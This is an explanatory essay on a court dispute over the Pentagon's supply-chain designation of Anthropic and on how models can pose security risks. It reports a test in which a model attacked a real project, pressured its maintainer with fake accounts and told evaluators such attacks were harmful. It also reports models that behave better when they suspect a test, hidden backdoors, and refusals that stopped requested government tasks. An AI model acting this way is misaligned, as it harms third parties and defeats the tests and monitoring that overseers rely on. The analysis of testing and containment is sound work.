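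The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. A disagreement over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

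The two courts described some of the same events differently. In California, the government's main example of a refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In Judge Lin's account, the disagreement over the operation was a question an Anthropic executive asked another supplier, and the company told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to the use.

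They also disagreed about motive. The D.C. majority found that the dispute was essentially about a contract, since the Pentagon kept doing business with Anthropic through two years of the company's public advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) includes this passage and adds that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

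Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

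Critics of the appeal ruling mostly object to how broadly it reads the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over the lawful military uses of a critical model.

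### Contract, assurance or security

Whether a supplier's control is a security matter depends on the form it takes. The table gives three examples from the drone's ground station.

| Form of control | Example | How the army could check | Kind of matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term of use | The supplier forbids the army to choose targets with the model | Read the contract before signing it | Contract |
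| Trained behaviour | The model refuses to summarise messages about casualties | Test it on realistic messages | Assurance |
| Access to the model | The supplier can switch the model off or alter the next version | Examine its connections, and who makes and approves new versions | Security |

The limits that Anthropic refused to drop were terms of use, and Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A buyer that finds such a term unacceptable can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael's memo did not raise it, and Judge Lin pointed to existing rules on subcontractors.

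A term of use can also contain useful assurance evidence. Anthropic opposed autonomous warfare partly because it believed Claude could not yet do it reliably, which is a statement about the model's operating scope. The army would similarly benefit if the drone's supplier warned that nobody had tested the drone over snow. Unlike a warning, though, a prohibition binds the buyer, and the Pentagon had a fair argument that the person who owns the risk should decide whether to fly anyway. Anthropic's limit on surveillance came partly from its concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, which testers could investigate. But Anthropic also thought the law had not kept up with AI, which no test could settle.

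Trained refusals are the best support for the Pentagon's concern. An operator who needs a summary during an attack cannot wait for the supplier to fix a refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, during the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both remarks would be just as true of a model from a supplier that had accepted every term. They are better reasons to test the model for refusals and keep a second model ready than to suspect sabotage.

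A poisoned version of the model is a real security concern, and the Pentagon could have made a stronger case for it. Ordinary trials would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor, so the Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model offer limited protection against a supplier that wanted to plant one. But the government more or less conceded that this is true of every supplier. To justify singling out this supplier, the Pentagon needed evidence that it was more likely than others to plant a backdoor. An open refusal to sign is weak evidence of that, because a company planning sabotage would do better to sign and say nothing. An early commentary in Lawfare similarly accepted that Claude raised real questions about the supplier's reliability but argued that the designation went beyond the statute.

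The Pentagon uses contracts to control how models behave. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates from October that require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and require suppliers to document how they comply. According to the guidance, a contractor further from the model's developer will usually have less information. A similar template could require a supplier to list the kinds of request its model tends to refuse, and the army could then check the list before an operation.

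### When the model is the source of the risk

A model can also cause harm that neither its supplier nor an enemy intended. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off. The institute says no harm resulted.

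The institute replayed the scenario for its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model did not attack less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who only questioned the model about right and wrong would therefore have been misled about what it would do. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

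One incident in a test with safeguards off shows that harmful conduct can begin without an outsider, though it can't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary service. Suppose the ground station's model attacked another organisation's computers while looking for information for its daily report. The accuracy testers would have counted mistakes in the reports, and the security staff would have looked for people breaking in. Neither check would have revealed what the model might do with the access it already had.

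### Models that suspect a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

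A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test weakens test evidence in much the same way as a backdoor. Ordinary trials almost never include a backdoor's trigger, and most also leave out this model's trigger, which is the absence of a test.

Suppose an evaluator gives the ground station's model 3,000 opportunities to misuse its access, and it takes none of them. By the rule of three, the evaluator would put the rate of misuse at no more than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only 120 of them resembled normal service in this respect. The bound for those conditions is

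3/120 = 2.5%

The evidence is 25 times weaker than it looked. Even that figure assumes the evaluator knows which 120 trials to count, but a model may suspect a test without showing it.

The institute's figure does not show that the model behaves worse when it suspects nothing. An evaluator could compare the two groups of trials, but 120 trials are too few to rule out a low rate of misuse. If the model misused its access in 1% of the cases where it suspected nothing, it would still have about a 30% chance of completing all 120 without any misuse (0.99^120 ≈ 0.30). So the lower rate of attacks by newer models may reflect better training, more suspicion or both. Anthropic accepts that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

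The trigger for this problem is much more common than a backdoor's. An enemy's mark might not appear for years, but nearly everything the ground station's model does in service happens outside a test. Monitoring should therefore work better here, provided that someone reads the logs and the model can't alter them. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying old messages from real patrols, if the army will share them.

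### Whether to call it a threat

Calling a model an insider threat implies that it means harm, but people can think a model is dangerous without believing that. Lin and colleagues use intent to separate security from safety, and it is unclear whether a model has intentions as a thief does. The label could also mislead an investigation. If the ground station's model disables a log, officials looking for a disloyal insider may question the supplier's foreign staff, even if the cause was a training method that rewarded the model for finishing reports quickly.

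The usual reply is that the protective measures are the same whatever the cause. The army can give the model access only to the drone's labels and the messages it needs. Ordinary program code can block connections to outside computers, a separate machine can keep the log, and a person can approve anything irreversible. These measures limit the damage whether the model is badly trained, is following instructions injected by an enemy, or contains a backdoor planted by the supplier. In a formal security claim, the team can treat every action the model's permissions allow as one the attacker could take, without deciding whether the model would try it.

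This reply is convincing about precautions but not about what happens after an incident. The army can dismiss a dishonest clerk, and the risk of prison may deter the next one. A model can't be deterred in that way, and if 40 ground stations run copies of it, all 40 have the same fault. The developers have to find the cause, retrain or replace the model and repeat the tests. A supplier whose model is called a "threat" could also lose its government business over a fault it reported honestly, and might then be less willing to report the next one. The reports that Banks and Gillibrand want would be more useful if they recorded what the model did and what access it had, and left intent aside until investigators had evidence about it.
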